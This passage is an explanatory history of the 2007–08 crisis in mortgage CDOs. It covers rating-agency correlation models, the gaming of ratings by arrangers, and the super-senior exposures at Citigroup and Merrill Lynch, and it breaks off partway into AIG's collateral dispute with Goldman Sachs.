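With one national factor, large and similar pools suffer the same share of defaults, so the 100 tranches all survive or all fail together, and repackaging them adds no safety. Real pools differ by region and lender, so their tranches would not always fail together, but their correlation could still be far above 0.3.

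An agency could catch this error only by looking through the securities to the mortgages, and none of the agencies did so when rating CDOs. Witt proposed testing a few Moody's deals against their underlying securities, and his superiors approved. The project stalled because contractual disagreements kept him from buying the software. When the housing market collapsed, Moody's raised its correlation assumption to two to three times its previous level.

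The pools were also less diversified than their long lists of securities suggested. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) found that, on average, 70 percent of the securities in ABS CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007 were backed directly by home loans, and another 19 percent were tranches of other CDOs backed by housing assets. About three-quarters of the mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006.

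### How small errors grow

Repackaging also magnifies mistakes about individual loans. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) starts with two bonds that each have a 10 percent chance of default. A bank pools them and issues a junior claim, which fails if either bond defaults, and a senior claim, which fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 1 percent chance of failing and the junior claim a 19 percent chance. Combining two such junior claims from separate pairs of bonds creates another senior claim, with a 3.6 percent chance of failing. This claim is safer than the original bonds, although the bank built it entirely from the riskier junior claims. If the bonds always default together, all these claims have the same 10 percent risk as the bonds.

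Coval and colleagues then simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5 percent chance of default over five years. They set the correlation at 0.2 within each pool and zero between pools. The bonds would have rated just below investment grade. Judged by Fitch's historical default rates, the senior tranche of each pool qualified as AAA and made up 88 percent of the deal. The mezzanine tranches barely reached investment grade, yet a second CDO built from them had senior and mezzanine tranches that both qualified as AAA.

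They warn that errors too small to change a bond's rating can drastically change the ratings of tranches built from such bonds. Even rating a single bond AAA or BBB requires great precision, because Fitch's historical default rates were 0.02 percent a year for AAA bonds and 0.38 percent for BBB bonds.

Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (2010) gives an example based on their work that makes the effect easy to calculate. A bank pools 100 mortgages, each with an independent 5 percent chance of default, and issues a tranche that fails if 10 or more default. The table shows what happens to this tranche, and to a similar one built from 100 such tranches, if the true default rate is 6 percent instead of 5.

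| Security | Chance of failure if 5% of mortgages default on average | Chance of failure if 6% do |
|---|---|---|
| One mortgage | 5% | 6% |
| Tranche that fails if 10 or more of 100 mortgages default | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| Tranche that fails if 10 or more of 100 such tranches fail | 0.05% | 25% |

After two rounds of repackaging, an error of one percentage point makes failure about 450 times as likely, even with no correlation. An ABS CDO built from the mezzanine tranches of mortgage securities had also been repackaged twice.

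The actual error was much larger than one point. Li recalled that when his team studied subprime mortgages a few years before the crisis, new loans were defaulting at least three times as often as those from earlier years, and in some cases six or seven times as often. In the one-factor example, tripling the mortgages' default probability to 15 percent raises the mezzanine tranche's chance of failing from 1.8 percent to 43 percent. Li was speaking a decade after the crisis and had his reputation to defend, but Barnett-Hart's finding about the loans of 2006 and 2007 is consistent with his account.

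### Gaming the ratings

An ABS CDO was profitable only if most of it could be sold as AAA, so bankers designed it around the agencies' tests. They could download CDO Evaluator and similar programs and check a planned deal before submitting it. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimization programs to find the highest-yielding pool that would still support large AAA tranches. Another said his firm had sold software for this purpose to investment banks.

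High yields usually mean investors see high risk, so a banker who searches for the best yield within a rating is likely to choose securities riskier than the rating suggests. Suppose securities with a certain rating have a 5 percent chance of default on average, but half have a 2 percent chance and half have an 8 percent chance. With a correlation of 0.3, the model gives a senior tranche with a 30 percent cushion a 1.4 percent chance of a loss. If the banker buys only the riskier half, the true chance is 3.9 percent, even though the ratings are right on average and the correlation is correct. Jorion suspected that a similar selection effect had misled LTCM's partners about their own trades, whereas the CDO arrangers were deliberately exploiting other people's estimates.

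Arrangers could also choose their agency. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, which fits the suspicion that issuers shopped for the most generous rating. But more than 80 percent of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, so shopping can explain only part of the failure. The agencies also had a financial reason to accommodate issuers. Coval and colleagues report that structured finance brought in 44 percent of Moody's revenue in 2006, compared with 32 percent from its traditional business, rating corporate bonds.

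The demand for high ratings then changed the mortgages themselves. Earlier buyers of BBB mortgage tranches had typically examined the loans carefully, but CDO managers outbid them and eventually bought almost all such tranches. Many of these managers relied on the ratings. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at one such firm which correlation model it used, he got a blank stare, because the firm had none of its own. Lenders could now sell weaker loans, so default rates from earlier years became less and less accurate.

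### Losses at four firms

Benmelech and Dlugosz compiled the write-downs that financial firms announced through January 2009. A firm writes down an asset when it lowers the asset's value in its accounts, so these figures include falls in market prices as well as missed payments.

| Firm | Write-downs on ABS CDOs | Share of the firm's crisis write-downs | Latest announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | $34.1 billion | 62% | October 2008 |
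| AIG | $33.2 billion | 50% | November 2008 |
| Merrill Lynch | $26.1 billion | 47% | October 2008 |
| UBS | $21.9 billion | 58% | August 2008 |

These four firms wrote down $115 billion on ABS CDOs, more than half of the $218 billion that all the firms in the survey wrote down on them. ABS CDOs made up 42 percent of the $520 billion in total crisis write-downs. Barnett-Hart attributes $542 billion of write-downs to CDOs alone, which is so close to the total for all assets that she may have used a figure for the whole crisis.

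The ratings failed along with the prices. According to Coval and colleagues, Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches of ABS CDOs in 2007, and the rating agencies later cut 27 of them to junk.

### Did the formula kill Wall Street?

In February 2009 the journalist Felix Salmon wrote in *Wired* that Li's formula would "go down in history as instrumental" in the losses that had crippled the financial system. The magazine's editors called it the formula that killed Wall Street.

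MacKenzie and Spears reply that Salmon blamed the wrong people and the wrong use of the model. The derivatives desks that had adopted Li's methods dealt mostly in corporate debt. Those desks had some very bad days, but a $1 billion loss does not destroy a global bank. The losses of $20 billion to $50 billion that could destroy one came from elsewhere. The agencies' ratings of ABS CDOs did far more damage. MacKenzie and Spears attribute the failure of those ratings to the separation between the mortgage and CDO groups, the use of default data from good years, the treatment of mortgage securities as if they were companies, and the gaming that followed.

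Some of this account comes from quants who had a strong motive to blame another department, but the write-downs largely support what they say. Firms lost $218 billion on ABS CDOs, compared with $53 billion on all corporate credit. J.P. Morgan, which did as much as any bank to spread the Gaussian copula, wrote down only $1.3 billion on ABS CDOs.

MacKenzie and Spears also note that the agencies had only partly moved to Li's version by the time of the crisis. This is limited evidence that Li's version did not cause the ratings to fail, since Standard & Poor's had switched before 2006, the peak year for ABS CDOs. Stronger evidence is that Li's innovation concerned when debts default, while the ratings failed because the agencies misjudged how many would default, and how many at once. CreditMetrics could have produced the same error with the same inputs.

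The formula's weakness is that it assigns a low probability to many debts suffering extreme shocks at once, which is when senior tranches lose money. Some quants proposed replacing it with a copula based on Student's t distribution, which makes joint extremes more likely. Li says users found that this made little difference to the value of CDO tranches. He was defending his own work, but the earlier example suggests that the agencies could have seen the danger without a better formula. When the same Gaussian model was applied directly to the mortgages, its estimate of the risk of the CDO's senior tranche was about 14 times that of the two-step method.

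Benmelech and Dlugosz put more of the blame on modeling, citing anecdotal evidence that the agencies relied too heavily on statistical models that failed to account for defaults driven by the whole economy. The two accounts are compatible, because the one-factor model has a term for the whole economy but an agency had to decide how much weight to give it. Standard & Poor's used the same weight it had used for companies. That choice was a judgment about whether house prices could fall across the country, but expressing it as a single correlation figure made it look like a technical setting.

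The Gaussian copula remained in use after the crisis. Banks had assumed that creditors would always recover 40 percent of a defaulted corporate debt, and they changed the model so that recoveries fall when the economy is weak. In 2018 Li said that all the major rating agencies still used the model to rate structured credit.

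## What the leaders of Citigroup and Merrill Lynch knew about their mortgage exposures

Citigroup and Merrill Lynch together wrote down about $60 billion on ABS CDOs, largely because they had kept the super-senior tranches. Their chief executives later said they did not learn until the summer or autumn of 2007 that their firms were keeping these tranches. Many people below them had known for much longer, and Citigroup's risk managers had set a limit on the tranches' face value.

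### Citigroup's promise to buy back CDO debt

Investors financed the super-senior tranches of some of Citigroup's CDOs by buying commercial paper, a form of debt that a borrower repays within months or even days, usually by selling new paper. From 2003 Citigroup promised these investors that it would buy the paper at an agreed price if nobody else wanted it. Bankers called this promise a liquidity put, because a put is the right to sell something at an agreed price.

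Suppose a CDO finances a $1 billion super-senior tranche with three-month paper, and every three months sells another $1 billion of paper to repay the last batch. If bad news about mortgages leads investors to refuse the new paper, Citigroup has to buy it for $1 billion. If the tranche is now worth $700 million, the bank has lost $300 million on something it had apparently sold. Investors are most likely to refuse the paper when they distrust the mortgages, so the bank's promise to provide cash also exposed it to mortgage losses.

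Nestor Dominguez, who jointly ran Citigroup's global CDO business, acknowledged in written answers to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) that the bank kept the tranche's risk "in the event of dislocations in the commercial paper market" and did not try to sell that exposure.

Citigroup gave the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission a list of 17 deals with liquidity puts that closed between July 2003 and March 2006. They accounted for about $25 billion of the bank's exposure in November 2007. *The Madness*, a chapter of the commission's 2011 report, explains that Citigroup's treasury department eventually stopped the use of these puts. The department managed the bank's cash, so it was probably worried about having to find $25 billion at short notice.

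After the treasury limited the liquidity puts, the CDO desk kept super-senior tranches directly, which added another $18 billion of exposure. Of the thirty deals in this group, 26 closed after the last liquidity put deal, the first of them the next day. Three closed in July and August 2007, when the subprime market was already in serious trouble.

Dominguez said the bank had tried to hedge its super-senior tranches, but few firms could take on such large positions for such small returns. He did not recall any discussion of selling them at a discount. The commission concluded that the desk could have sold most of the $18 billion only at a loss. Both accounts suggest that Citigroup could have found buyers, but only below the price in its books.

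### Why the tranches looked riskless

Citigroup generally valued the tranches at full face value (par) until June 30, 2007. Murray Barnes, who oversaw the market risk of Citigroup's credit trading from 2005, explained in *Testimony of Murray Barnes Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010) that the bank compared them with similar AAA tranches from recent deals. Some of those deals were between financial institutions, including ones that insured super-senior tranches. Prices from such a market are weak evidence of what an outside investor would pay for $18 billion of the tranches.

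Richard Bookstaber, a former head of risk management at Citigroup, told the commission that a growing inventory is a sign that prices are wrong. He called the result "a hidden subsidy of the CDO business." The CDO desk could report a profit on a deal without deducting the loss it would have taken by selling the top tranche.

The steady valuations also reduced the capital that the bank had to hold against its trading assets, as calculated by its own models. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Citigroup judged that it needed to hold effectively no capital against the super-senior tranches of some CDOs, because their prices hardly moved.

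The bank's stress tests had the same weakness. Barnes described three of them in his written answers to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, and each had a three-month horizon.

| Stress test | Method | Loss on super-senior tranches before September 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | Apply past three-month market moves, going back to the late 1990s, to today's positions | Zero |
| Worst-case move | Add up the worst past loss from each risk factor, as if all of them happened at once | Zero |
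| Risk manager's estimate | Use judgment to estimate a loss with a 3 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded | Very small |

The second test gives the bank no credit for diversification, but it still shows no loss from prices that have never moved, because it adds up each price's worst past move and those are all zero.

The third test was meant to add the judgment missing from the other two. Its target of 3 in 10,000 corresponds to one three-month period in about 830 years, but the bank had roughly ten years of data. Before 2007 the risk managers assumed that the extra yield investors demanded on super-senior tranches might rise by as much as half, which they considered conservative. If that extra yield was 0.2 percentage points, it would have risen to 0.3. A security whose price falls by 5 percent when its yield rises by one point would then lose 0.5 percent, or about $215 million on $43 billion.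 In November 2007 Citigroup estimated that its subprime holdings had lost $8 billion to $11 billion in about a month.

Barnes admitted that even the third test had relied too much on past experience, in which super-senior tranches had never taken losses. Citigroup relied on ratings, as was normal in the industry, and did not examine the mortgages behind them. Prince told the commission that he did not believe the bank had used its own tools before 2007 to assess the mortgage securities inside CDOs.

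### From the CDO desk to Charles Prince

Information about the tranches could reach Prince by two routes. The CDO desk reported through several layers of managers to Thomas Maheras, who ran Citigroup's capital markets business from 2004 and became co-head of the investment bank in January 2007. Barnes reported to the investment bank's head of market risk, who reported to the chief risk officer, David Bushnell.

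The risk managers were formally independent of the traders, who did not set their pay, and were apparently well informed. Barnes testified that his department sent daily risk reports and weekly commentary to senior business and risk managers. It also set a limit on the face value of the super-senior positions, including the liquidity puts.

Most of UBS's business lines had no limit on face value. Citigroup had one, and its exposure still reached $43 billion. Risk managers can check such a limit without a model, but someone has to decide how high to set it. Barnes's department set limits partly according to each business's goals, and traders could ask for higher limits at any time. The department also shared the general view that the tranches carried almost no risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised Citigroup's main bank, later found that the bank's risk managers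 had granted exceptions and raised limits instead of restraining the businesses.

In *Testimony of Thomas Maheras*, Maheras (2010) said CDOs had not been a focus of his until early 2007, and he stressed how small the business was. In 2006, its best year, it brought in less than 2 percent of the investment bank's $27 billion in revenue, or at most about $540 million. Revenue was a poor guide to the bank's potential losses because the super-senior tranches earned so little for their size. Citigroup's eventual write-downs on ABS CDOs were more than 60 times the business's 2006 revenue.

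When the lower-rated tranches began to fall in early 2007, Maheras became involved and the bank cut its holdings of them. The decline was a strong warning about the mortgages, but he applied it only to the lower-rated tranches. That summer and autumn, he still believed the super-senior tranches were safe, based on what he understood from the experts in the business.

Prince was a lawyer who had spent most of his career as a general counsel. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), he recalled that almost his first act as chief executive in October 2003 was to appoint Bushnell, a former trader, as chief risk officer, because the previous one did not understand the securities business in detail. He also had Bushnell report directly to him. The two men met every Monday morning with the heads of the main businesses, and Bushnell gave an update along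 with the others.

This arrangement was sensible for a chief executive who could not check the risks himself, but it worked only if Bushnell thought the super-senior tranches worth mentioning or Prince asked about them. In its written follow-up questions, the commission did not ask Bushnell what he had passed on.

Prince also talked with Robert Rubin three or four times a day when both were in the office. Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who had once run Goldman Sachs, chaired the executive committee of Citigroup's board and advised on strategy. According to the commission's final report, both men said they had not known before September 2007 about the liquidity puts or the super-senior tranches the bank had kept.

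Even if Prince had known about the exposure earlier, it might not have changed much. In the testimony quoted by HousingWire, he compared $40 billion of "AAA rated, zero risk paper" with a balance sheet of $2 trillion, and said it would not have caught his attention. The $40 billion was 2 percent of the balance sheet but a third of Citigroup's shareholders' equity, which was about $120 billion at the end of 2006, so his comparison made sense only if the rating was right.

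Rubin is harder to explain in this way, because he already understood the limits of models. He told the commission that mathematical models "cannot perfectly capture the complexity of real life," and he had published his worries about derivatives in 2003. He wanted regulators to add a second capital requirement that did not depend on complicated models. But his general skepticism apparently never led him to ask what Citigroup itself was holding because of a rating.

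### $13 billion in public, $55 billion in the boardroom

On July 20, 2007, Citigroup's chief financial officer, Gary Crittenden, told analysts that the company's investment bank had cut its subprime exposure from $24 billion to $13 billion. Citigroup repeated the $13 billion figure when it announced its third-quarter results on October 15. A presentation to the board's audit and risk committee that same day showed a larger total.

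| Category | In the board presentation | In the public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Positions labeled "subprime exposure" | $13 billion | Yes |
| Super-senior tranches held directly | $16 billion | No |
| Liquidity puts and similar promises | $27 billion | No |
| Total, as the commission reported it | $55 billion | $13 billion |

The categories add up to $56 billion, presumably because of rounding. Dominguez later divided the same $43 billion into $18 billion of tranches and $25 billion of commercial paper.

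The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission asked Prince and Rubin to explain the gap. Prince answered that the presentation had described the $13 billion as the total subprime exposure and had listed the $43 billion separately. He wrote that people inside and outside the bank regarded the super-senior positions as fundamentally different because they seemed so unlikely to lose value. He thought he had attended the meeting, but said he had not prepared or reviewed the presentation beforehand. Rubin replied that he was not a member of the committee, had not helped draft the presentation and did not recall reviewing it.

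Prince's explanation plausibly describes how bankers sorted their positions, but it doesn't justify leaving out the $43 billion. A shareholder who doubted that super-senior tranches were safe could not act on that doubt without knowing the bank held them, whereas the board could see both figures.

A presentation on Citi's subprime business, which the bank gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June 2007, also weakens the explanation (Citi, 2007). One page showed where the exposure lay. It covered securities awaiting packaging into CDOs, the trading books and retained tranches, and listed super-senior tranches separately. Whoever wrote the page thought super-senior tranches belonged in an account of the bank's subprime exposure, four months before the bank left them out of the October figure.

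Citigroup was also changing how it valued its CDOs. Banks had stopped issuing new ones by September, so it had no recent deals to use for comparison. It built a model that projected payments from the underlying mortgages, using assumptions about house prices, employment and interest rates. At the end of September the model produced only a very small write-down, which may have reassured the people preparing the October results.

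On November 4, a day after an employee named Richard Bowen emailed Rubin and others about poor mortgage underwriting, Citigroup announced the $43 billion CDO exposure and Prince resigned. Federal regulators reported that month that the size and origin of the exposure had surprised many senior managers and directors. "The liquidity put exposure was not well known," they wrote. This contradicts Maheras, who strongly believed that the board and top management had received appropriate information. The regulators' account is more reliable because they wrote it close to the events, although they also had to explain their own failure to notice the exposure.

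### The case over Citigroup's disclosures

In July 2010 Citigroup agreed to pay $75 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had misled investors by reporting $13 billion or less of subprime exposure when it had more than $50 billion. Crittenden paid $100,000, and Arthur Tildesley, the former head of investor relations, paid $80,000. The SEC said both men had repeatedly received information about the full exposure. Neither they nor the bank admitted or denied the allegations.

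Black (2015), a former bank regulator and fierce critic of the industry, describes this as a suit for securities fraud. The SEC relied mainly on a provision that covers misleading statements made through negligence, so it did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. The settlement is good evidence that the full figure had reached the finance department before October 15. It is weaker evidence about Prince and Rubin, whom the SEC did not charge.

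Barnes and Maheras testified in April 2010, three months before the settlement and while shareholders were suing Citigroup, which agreed in 2012 to pay them $590 million. The commission had reminded witnesses that they could face up to five years in prison for a deliberate false statement. Witnesses in this position are unlikely to tell a lie that a document could expose, but they have strong reasons to say they don't remember conversations and to call the losses unforeseeable.

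The written answers of Dominguez, Barnes and Prince came in a single letter from a law firm that also represented Citigroup, and the bank had supplied some of the information in them. Barnes, Maheras and Prince all called the events of 2007 "unprecedented". Their shared account may be true, but they can't be treated as three independent sources because of how they prepared.

Some of their statements deserve more weight because they were embarrassing. Barnes, for example, gained little by revealing that two stress tests had shown no loss. Prince's remark about the $40 billion is more ambiguous, because it made him look incurious but also supported the argument that nobody could have expected him to act.

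### Merrill Lynch's race for first place

Merrill Lynch came late to CDOs. In 2003 it told Dow Kim, the new co-president of its markets and investment banking business, to raise revenue where the firm lagged behind its rivals. Kim hired Chris Ricciardi from Credit Suisse, and Merrill rose from fifteenth to second among CDO arrangers. Ricciardi left in February 2006. Former employees alleged in a lawsuit that Kim then told the team to do "whatever it takes" to become number one. Kim told the commission that he did not recall specific conversations but had wanted people to know Merrill would commit its balance sheet to the business.

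Merrill ranked first in creating mortgage-related CDOs in 2006, with $38.9 billion against $21.3 billion at second-placed Morgan Stanley, according to commission figures quoted in Wall Street On Parade's *The Criminal Case Against Merrill Lynch*.

Much of the demand for these CDOs came from other CDOs. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that CDO managers bought most of the mezzanine tranches in the deals that Merrill sold from late 2006, and were the only buyers of one Merrill CDO. Few of them wanted super-senior tranches. AIG had insured some of these for Merrill but stopped insuring new ones in 2006, so Merrill turned to specialist bond insurers.

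In the summer of 2006, Merrill's managers noticed that Citigroup was keeping super-senior tranches for tiny returns, which allowed it to offer better terms to buyers of the riskier tranches. Merrill chose to compete, and increasingly kept super-senior tranches without insurance, when it could have taken Citigroup's approach as a sign that the business no longer made money at prices that reflected the risk.

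That July Merrill removed Jeff Kronthal, an experienced mortgage executive who supervised the CDO business, and Osman Semerci took charge of fixed income. Journalists describe Kronthal as cautious about how much CDO risk the firm should keep. Merrill's chief executive, Stanley O'Neal, may have wanted to silence a skeptic, but a firm chasing market share might also replace a manager for expanding the business too slowly. Either way, the firm lost someone likely to question its CDO holdings just as they began to grow fast.

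At the end of 2006 Kim told his staff to reduce credit risk across the board. But Merrill still held large amounts of mortgage securities that it had bought for future CDOs. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes how banks rushed in early 2007 to clear such securities by packing them into new CDOs, which left Merrill, Citigroup and UBS with ever more super-senior tranches. As at UBS, this could look like a reduction in risk, because AAA tranches were replacing BBB securities.

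Some Merrill Lynch traders reportedly called its mortgage portfolio of more than $30 billion the "Voldemort Book," after the Harry Potter villain whose name other characters avoid saying, and colleagues discouraged any mention of it. InvestmentNews' *The cause of Merrill's downfall* attributes the story to the journalist Greg Farrell's book *Crash of the Titans*. If this account is accurate, the people closest to the portfolio were uneasy about it well before their superiors were.

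### What O'Neal learned in July 2007

Merrill's executives first formally told the board about the accumulated CDOs on July 22, 2007. Dale Lattanzio, who jointly ran fixed income in the Americas, had prepared a presentation for the board's finance committee. O'Neal told the commission that he learned from this presentation that Merrill was keeping super-senior tranches. The blogger Biloxi (2011) reproduces the relevant passage of the commission's report.

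O'Neal said he was startled to learn that Merrill was keeping part of the CDOs, because he had assumed that customer demand drove the business. He could have asked a year earlier why Merrill had to keep any of them if customers wanted them. The question required no mathematics, and O'Neal, who had been Merrill's chief financial officer, was well equipped to follow the answer.

The presentation put the losses so far at $73 million, or 0.2 percent of a net holding of about $32 billion. O'Neal said the figures did not sound "alarm bells," and he described a "dawning awareness" as estimates of the losses grew during the summer and September.

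A loss of 0.2 percent was reassuring only if the valuation was sound. The commission didn't report how Lattanzio's team had calculated the valuation, but the team probably couldn't observe a price directly because the security had so few buyers. The board also needed an estimate of how much Merrill would lose if it had to sell, or if house prices fell by a given amount. By the time the board received such estimates, Merrill had little chance of selling near the July valuation.

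On October 5 Merrill announced a $4.5 billion write-down on CDOs and subprime mortgages. O'Neal said publicly that the firm could "do a better job in managing this risk" (Foley 2007, *Merrill writes off $5.5bn in largest credit loss so far*).

Less than three weeks later the write-down had risen to $7.9 billion, of which $6.9 billion was on CDOs. Merrill said it had re-examined its CDO positions using more conservative assumptions, according to the Risk.net article *Merrill Lynch reports $5.6 billion losses on FICC business*. Most of the increase therefore seems to have come from the new assumptions rather than new market events, which shows how uncertain the earlier estimates were.

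### $55 billion, $32.2 billion and $15.2 billion

On October 21, Merrill's executives gave the board a detailed review of how the firm had acquired its CDO holdings. Three days later, the firm told investors about its exposure for the first time. The exposure figures in circulation appear to conflict because they measure different things.

| Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $32.2 billion | July 2007, the peak | Super-senior exposure after subtracting hedges |
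| $55 billion | September 2007 | Retained CDO positions before subtracting hedges |
| $15.2 billion | October 2007 board meeting and earnings call | Super-senior exposure after subtracting hedges and write-downs |

HousingWire gives a slightly lower figure, $30.4 billion, for the holding that startled O'Neal.

The net exposure fell by $17 billion between July and October because Merrill hedged, sold and wrote down positions. Even if all $6.9 billion of the CDO write-downs applied to super-senior tranches, at least $10 billion of the decline must have come from hedging and sales. Hedging reduces the net figure without removing anything from the firm's books, so the gross figure could still be $55 billion.

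The roughly $40 billion difference between Merrill's $55 billion portfolio and its $15.2 billion net position consisted mainly of positions that AIG and the specialist insurers had promised to cover. If the whole portfolio fell by 40 percent, Merrill would lose about $6 billion on its net position with the insurers paying in full, or $22 billion with them paying nothing. The net figure was therefore useful only to someone who also knew how much depended on the insurers, whose own finances were weakening for the same reason as Merrill's.

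When analysts asked about this on the October 24 call, O'Neal and the chief financial officer, Jeff Edwards, refused to give the gross exposure. Edwards said he did not want to get into the details and called the firm's disclosure "extraordinarily high." It would have been better to start disclosing the exposure two days after the board's July meeting, but Merrill had released its second-quarter results before that meeting. In its quarterly filing in November, after O'Neal had gone, Merrill finally told investors that its net CDO exposure had been $33.9 billion at the end of June.

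O'Neal resigned on October 30 with a package worth $161.1 million. 6abc's *Merrill Lynch posts record loss* reported that Merrill and Citigroup each lost nearly $10 billion in the fourth quarter, Citigroup's largest quarterly loss in 196 years.

In July 2008 Merrill agreed to sell super-senior tranches with a face value of $30.6 billion to the investment firm Lone Star for $6.7 billion, or 22 cents on the dollar. Merrill lent Lone Star three-quarters of the price, so the cash payment came to about 5.5 cents on the dollar (*Actual Merrill CDO Sale*, 2008). A forced seller in a bad market gets a poor price, so the sale does not prove that the tranches were worth only 22 cents on the dollar a year earlier. But Merrill had valued the same tranches at $11.1 billion a month before the sale, so its estimates were still far too high after a year of write-downs.

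Merrill's shareholders sued over its disclosures, and the firm agreed in 2009 to pay them $475 million. In 2013 it paid $131.8 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled CDO buyers about who chose the assets. According to the SEC's order, investors in one $1.5 billion deal were not told that the hedge fund Magnetar could object to assets the CDO's manager had selected. The SEC case did not address what O'Neal knew about Merrill's own holdings.

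### What failed at each firm

Citigroup's main failure was that it did not understand the risk of its mortgage exposures. It had hardly any model of its own, although the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the big CDO arrangers "had believed their own models." Citigroup instead adopted the rating agencies' conclusion and based its valuations, limits and stress tests on it. Risk managers who knew the size of the position therefore saw no reason to alarm anyone.

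Reporting failed too, since Prince and Rubin apparently did not hear about the exposure until September 2007. Different parts of the bank held offsetting positions in the same CDOs, which made the total hard to work out. Prince's testimony suggests that an earlier report would have changed little unless it had explained how the tranches could lose money. Still, if someone had shown him the position, he could have asked why the bank was keeping so much of something that earned so little.

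Merrill's most damaging failure was that nobody at the top asked where the unsold CDO tranches went. O'Neal knew the firm was fighting for first place in CDOs, and he had authority over everyone who could have told him. The reporting was also bad. The board received its first formal account at a meeting in July 2007, when the exposure was at its peak, and the "Voldemort" story suggests that some staff preferred to keep quiet. Poor understanding did most of its harm after that meeting, when a loss estimate of $73 million persuaded O'Neal that he had time.

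This judgment relies heavily on O'Neal's word that the July presentation surprised him. He had the same reasons as Citigroup's executives to say he had learned late, and few documents could confirm or contradict his account of what he knew. If he knew earlier, the reporting worked better than he claimed and his failure to question the position was worse.

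## AIG's model of default losses and the collateral calls it did not cover

Merrill Lynch's net mortgage exposure looked manageable partly because AIG had promised to cover losses on some of its super-senior tranches. AIG had made the same promise to other banks on tens of billions of dollars of CDOs. It relied on a model that predicted almost no losses from defaults, but most of its contracts required it to post cash collateral if the tranches fell far enough in price.

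### A small fee for an unlikely loss

AIG sold this protection through AIG Financial Products, a unit in Connecticut and London that Joseph Cassano ran. Suppose a bank pays the unit 0.1 percent a year to insure a $1 billion super-senior tranche for seven years, a total of $7 million. If there is a 0.1 percent chance that defaults will cost the tranche a tenth of its value, the expected loss is $100,000. AIG puts up no cash at the start, so nearly the whole fee looks like profit.

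These figures are invented, but the reasoning resembles the unit's own. Gene Park, one of its managing directors, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the unit tried to make each deal "virtually riskless, and get paid a small premium." Salmon's *How AIG Failed* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report in which a former senior executive said the model had helped convince Cassano that such fees were "free money."

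Banks wanted a seller that would survive a disaster, and AIG was rated AAA until 2005. According to *The CDO Machine*, insurers must set aside a reserve when they sell a policy, but regulators did not treat credit default swaps as insurance. AIG Financial Products made no provision for a fall in the tranches' value.

*AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) reports that at the end of 2007 AIG had sold swaps on $527 billion of debt. Banks had bought $379 billion of this protection mainly to reduce the capital regulators required them to hold, and AIG lost little on it. The damage came from the $78 billion of swaps on CDOs backed largely by mortgages. AIG had no position that would gain if house prices fell.

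### What Gorton's model estimated

Gary Gorton, a finance professor who consulted for AIG, designed the model that the unit used to judge the risk of each swap. The model estimated the likelihood of default from historical data. The unit concluded, with a high level of confidence, that it would suffer no realized economic loss on the safest tranches.

This conclusion, like a value-at-risk of zero, did not indicate how large a loss might be. The word "realized" narrows the conclusion further, to money that AIG would lose permanently. Assuming a more severe recession would have raised the estimate of defaults, but it would not have shown what traders would pay for the tranches in the meantime.

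According to the *Journal* report that Salmon quotes, AIG knew that the model did not measure future collateral calls or write-downs. AIG's executives, not Gorton, chose which swaps to sell and set their prices, according to the *Journal*'s reporting in Crossing Wall Street's *The Fall of AIG*.

Some employees also doubted AIG's assumptions about defaults. In 2005 Gorton told Park that subprime and similar mortgages made up only a small part of the CDOs. Park asked a colleague to check, and the share was far higher. Andrew Forster, the unit's head of credit trading, asked Gorton by email whether deals full of such mortgages were "really the same risk as other deals."

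Park and others persuaded Cassano to stop selling protection on subprime CDOs by February 2006. But the unit completed 37 more deals while it studied the problem and finished work already under way, and one of those CDOs was 93 percent subprime, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011). Managers of some insured CDOs could replace old mortgages with new ones, including the especially weak loans of 2006 and 2007, so AIG's default risk could rise after it stopped selling swaps.

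Park objected because borrowers might default. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that neither he nor most of his colleagues knew at the time that AIG would owe collateral if the tranches merely lost market value.

### Defaults, prices and collateral

The swaps could hurt AIG in three ways:

- **Defaults.** If enough borrowers defaulted for losses to reach the super-senior tranche, AIG had to cover them.
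- **Falls in market value.** If investors came to see a default as more likely, the price of new protection rose. AIG then had to report a loss on the protection it had already sold more cheaply.
- **Collateral.** If a tranche's value fell past an agreed threshold, or if a rating agency downgraded AIG, many contracts required AIG to give the bank collateral. The bank would return it if the tranche recovered, but AIG had to find the cash at once.

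Gorton's model addressed only defaults. It would have suited the specialist bond insurers better, because insurance rules barred them from paying out before actual losses occurred.

The thresholds varied widely. The table below applies a 20 percent fall in value to AIG's contracts with three banks, using terms from December 2007 that McDonald and Paulson list. It assumes that AIG posts collateral only for the part of the fall above the threshold, and that a downgrade of AIG removes the threshold.

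| Bank | Amount insured | Threshold | Collateral due after a 20% fall | Collateral due if AIG is also downgraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $17.09 billion | 4% | $2.7 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Société Générale | $18.64 billion | 8% | $2.2 billion | $3.7 billion |
| RBS | $1.35 billion | None | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |

AIG would owe these three banks $5.2 billion in collateral, or $7.4 billion after a downgrade, even if every tranche eventually paid in full. At the hypothetical fee of 0.1 percent, it would earn about $37 million a year from them.

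Cassano and Alan Frost, the unit's main swap salesman, knew about the collateral terms. AIG's chief executive, Martin Sullivan, its chief financial officer and its chief risk officer all said they learned of the terms only when the demands began in July 2007, according to *Early 2007*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. Ignorance of the terms was a convenient defense, but also an embarrassing one for the executives responsible for AIG's cash and risk.

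### The dispute with Goldman Sachs

On July 27, 2007, Goldman Sachs demanded $1.8 billion of collateral from AIG. An AIG trader called the demand "well bigger than we ever planned for." Truthout reports that Goldman bought its first protection against AIG's failure the same day, through swaps that would pay $100 million.

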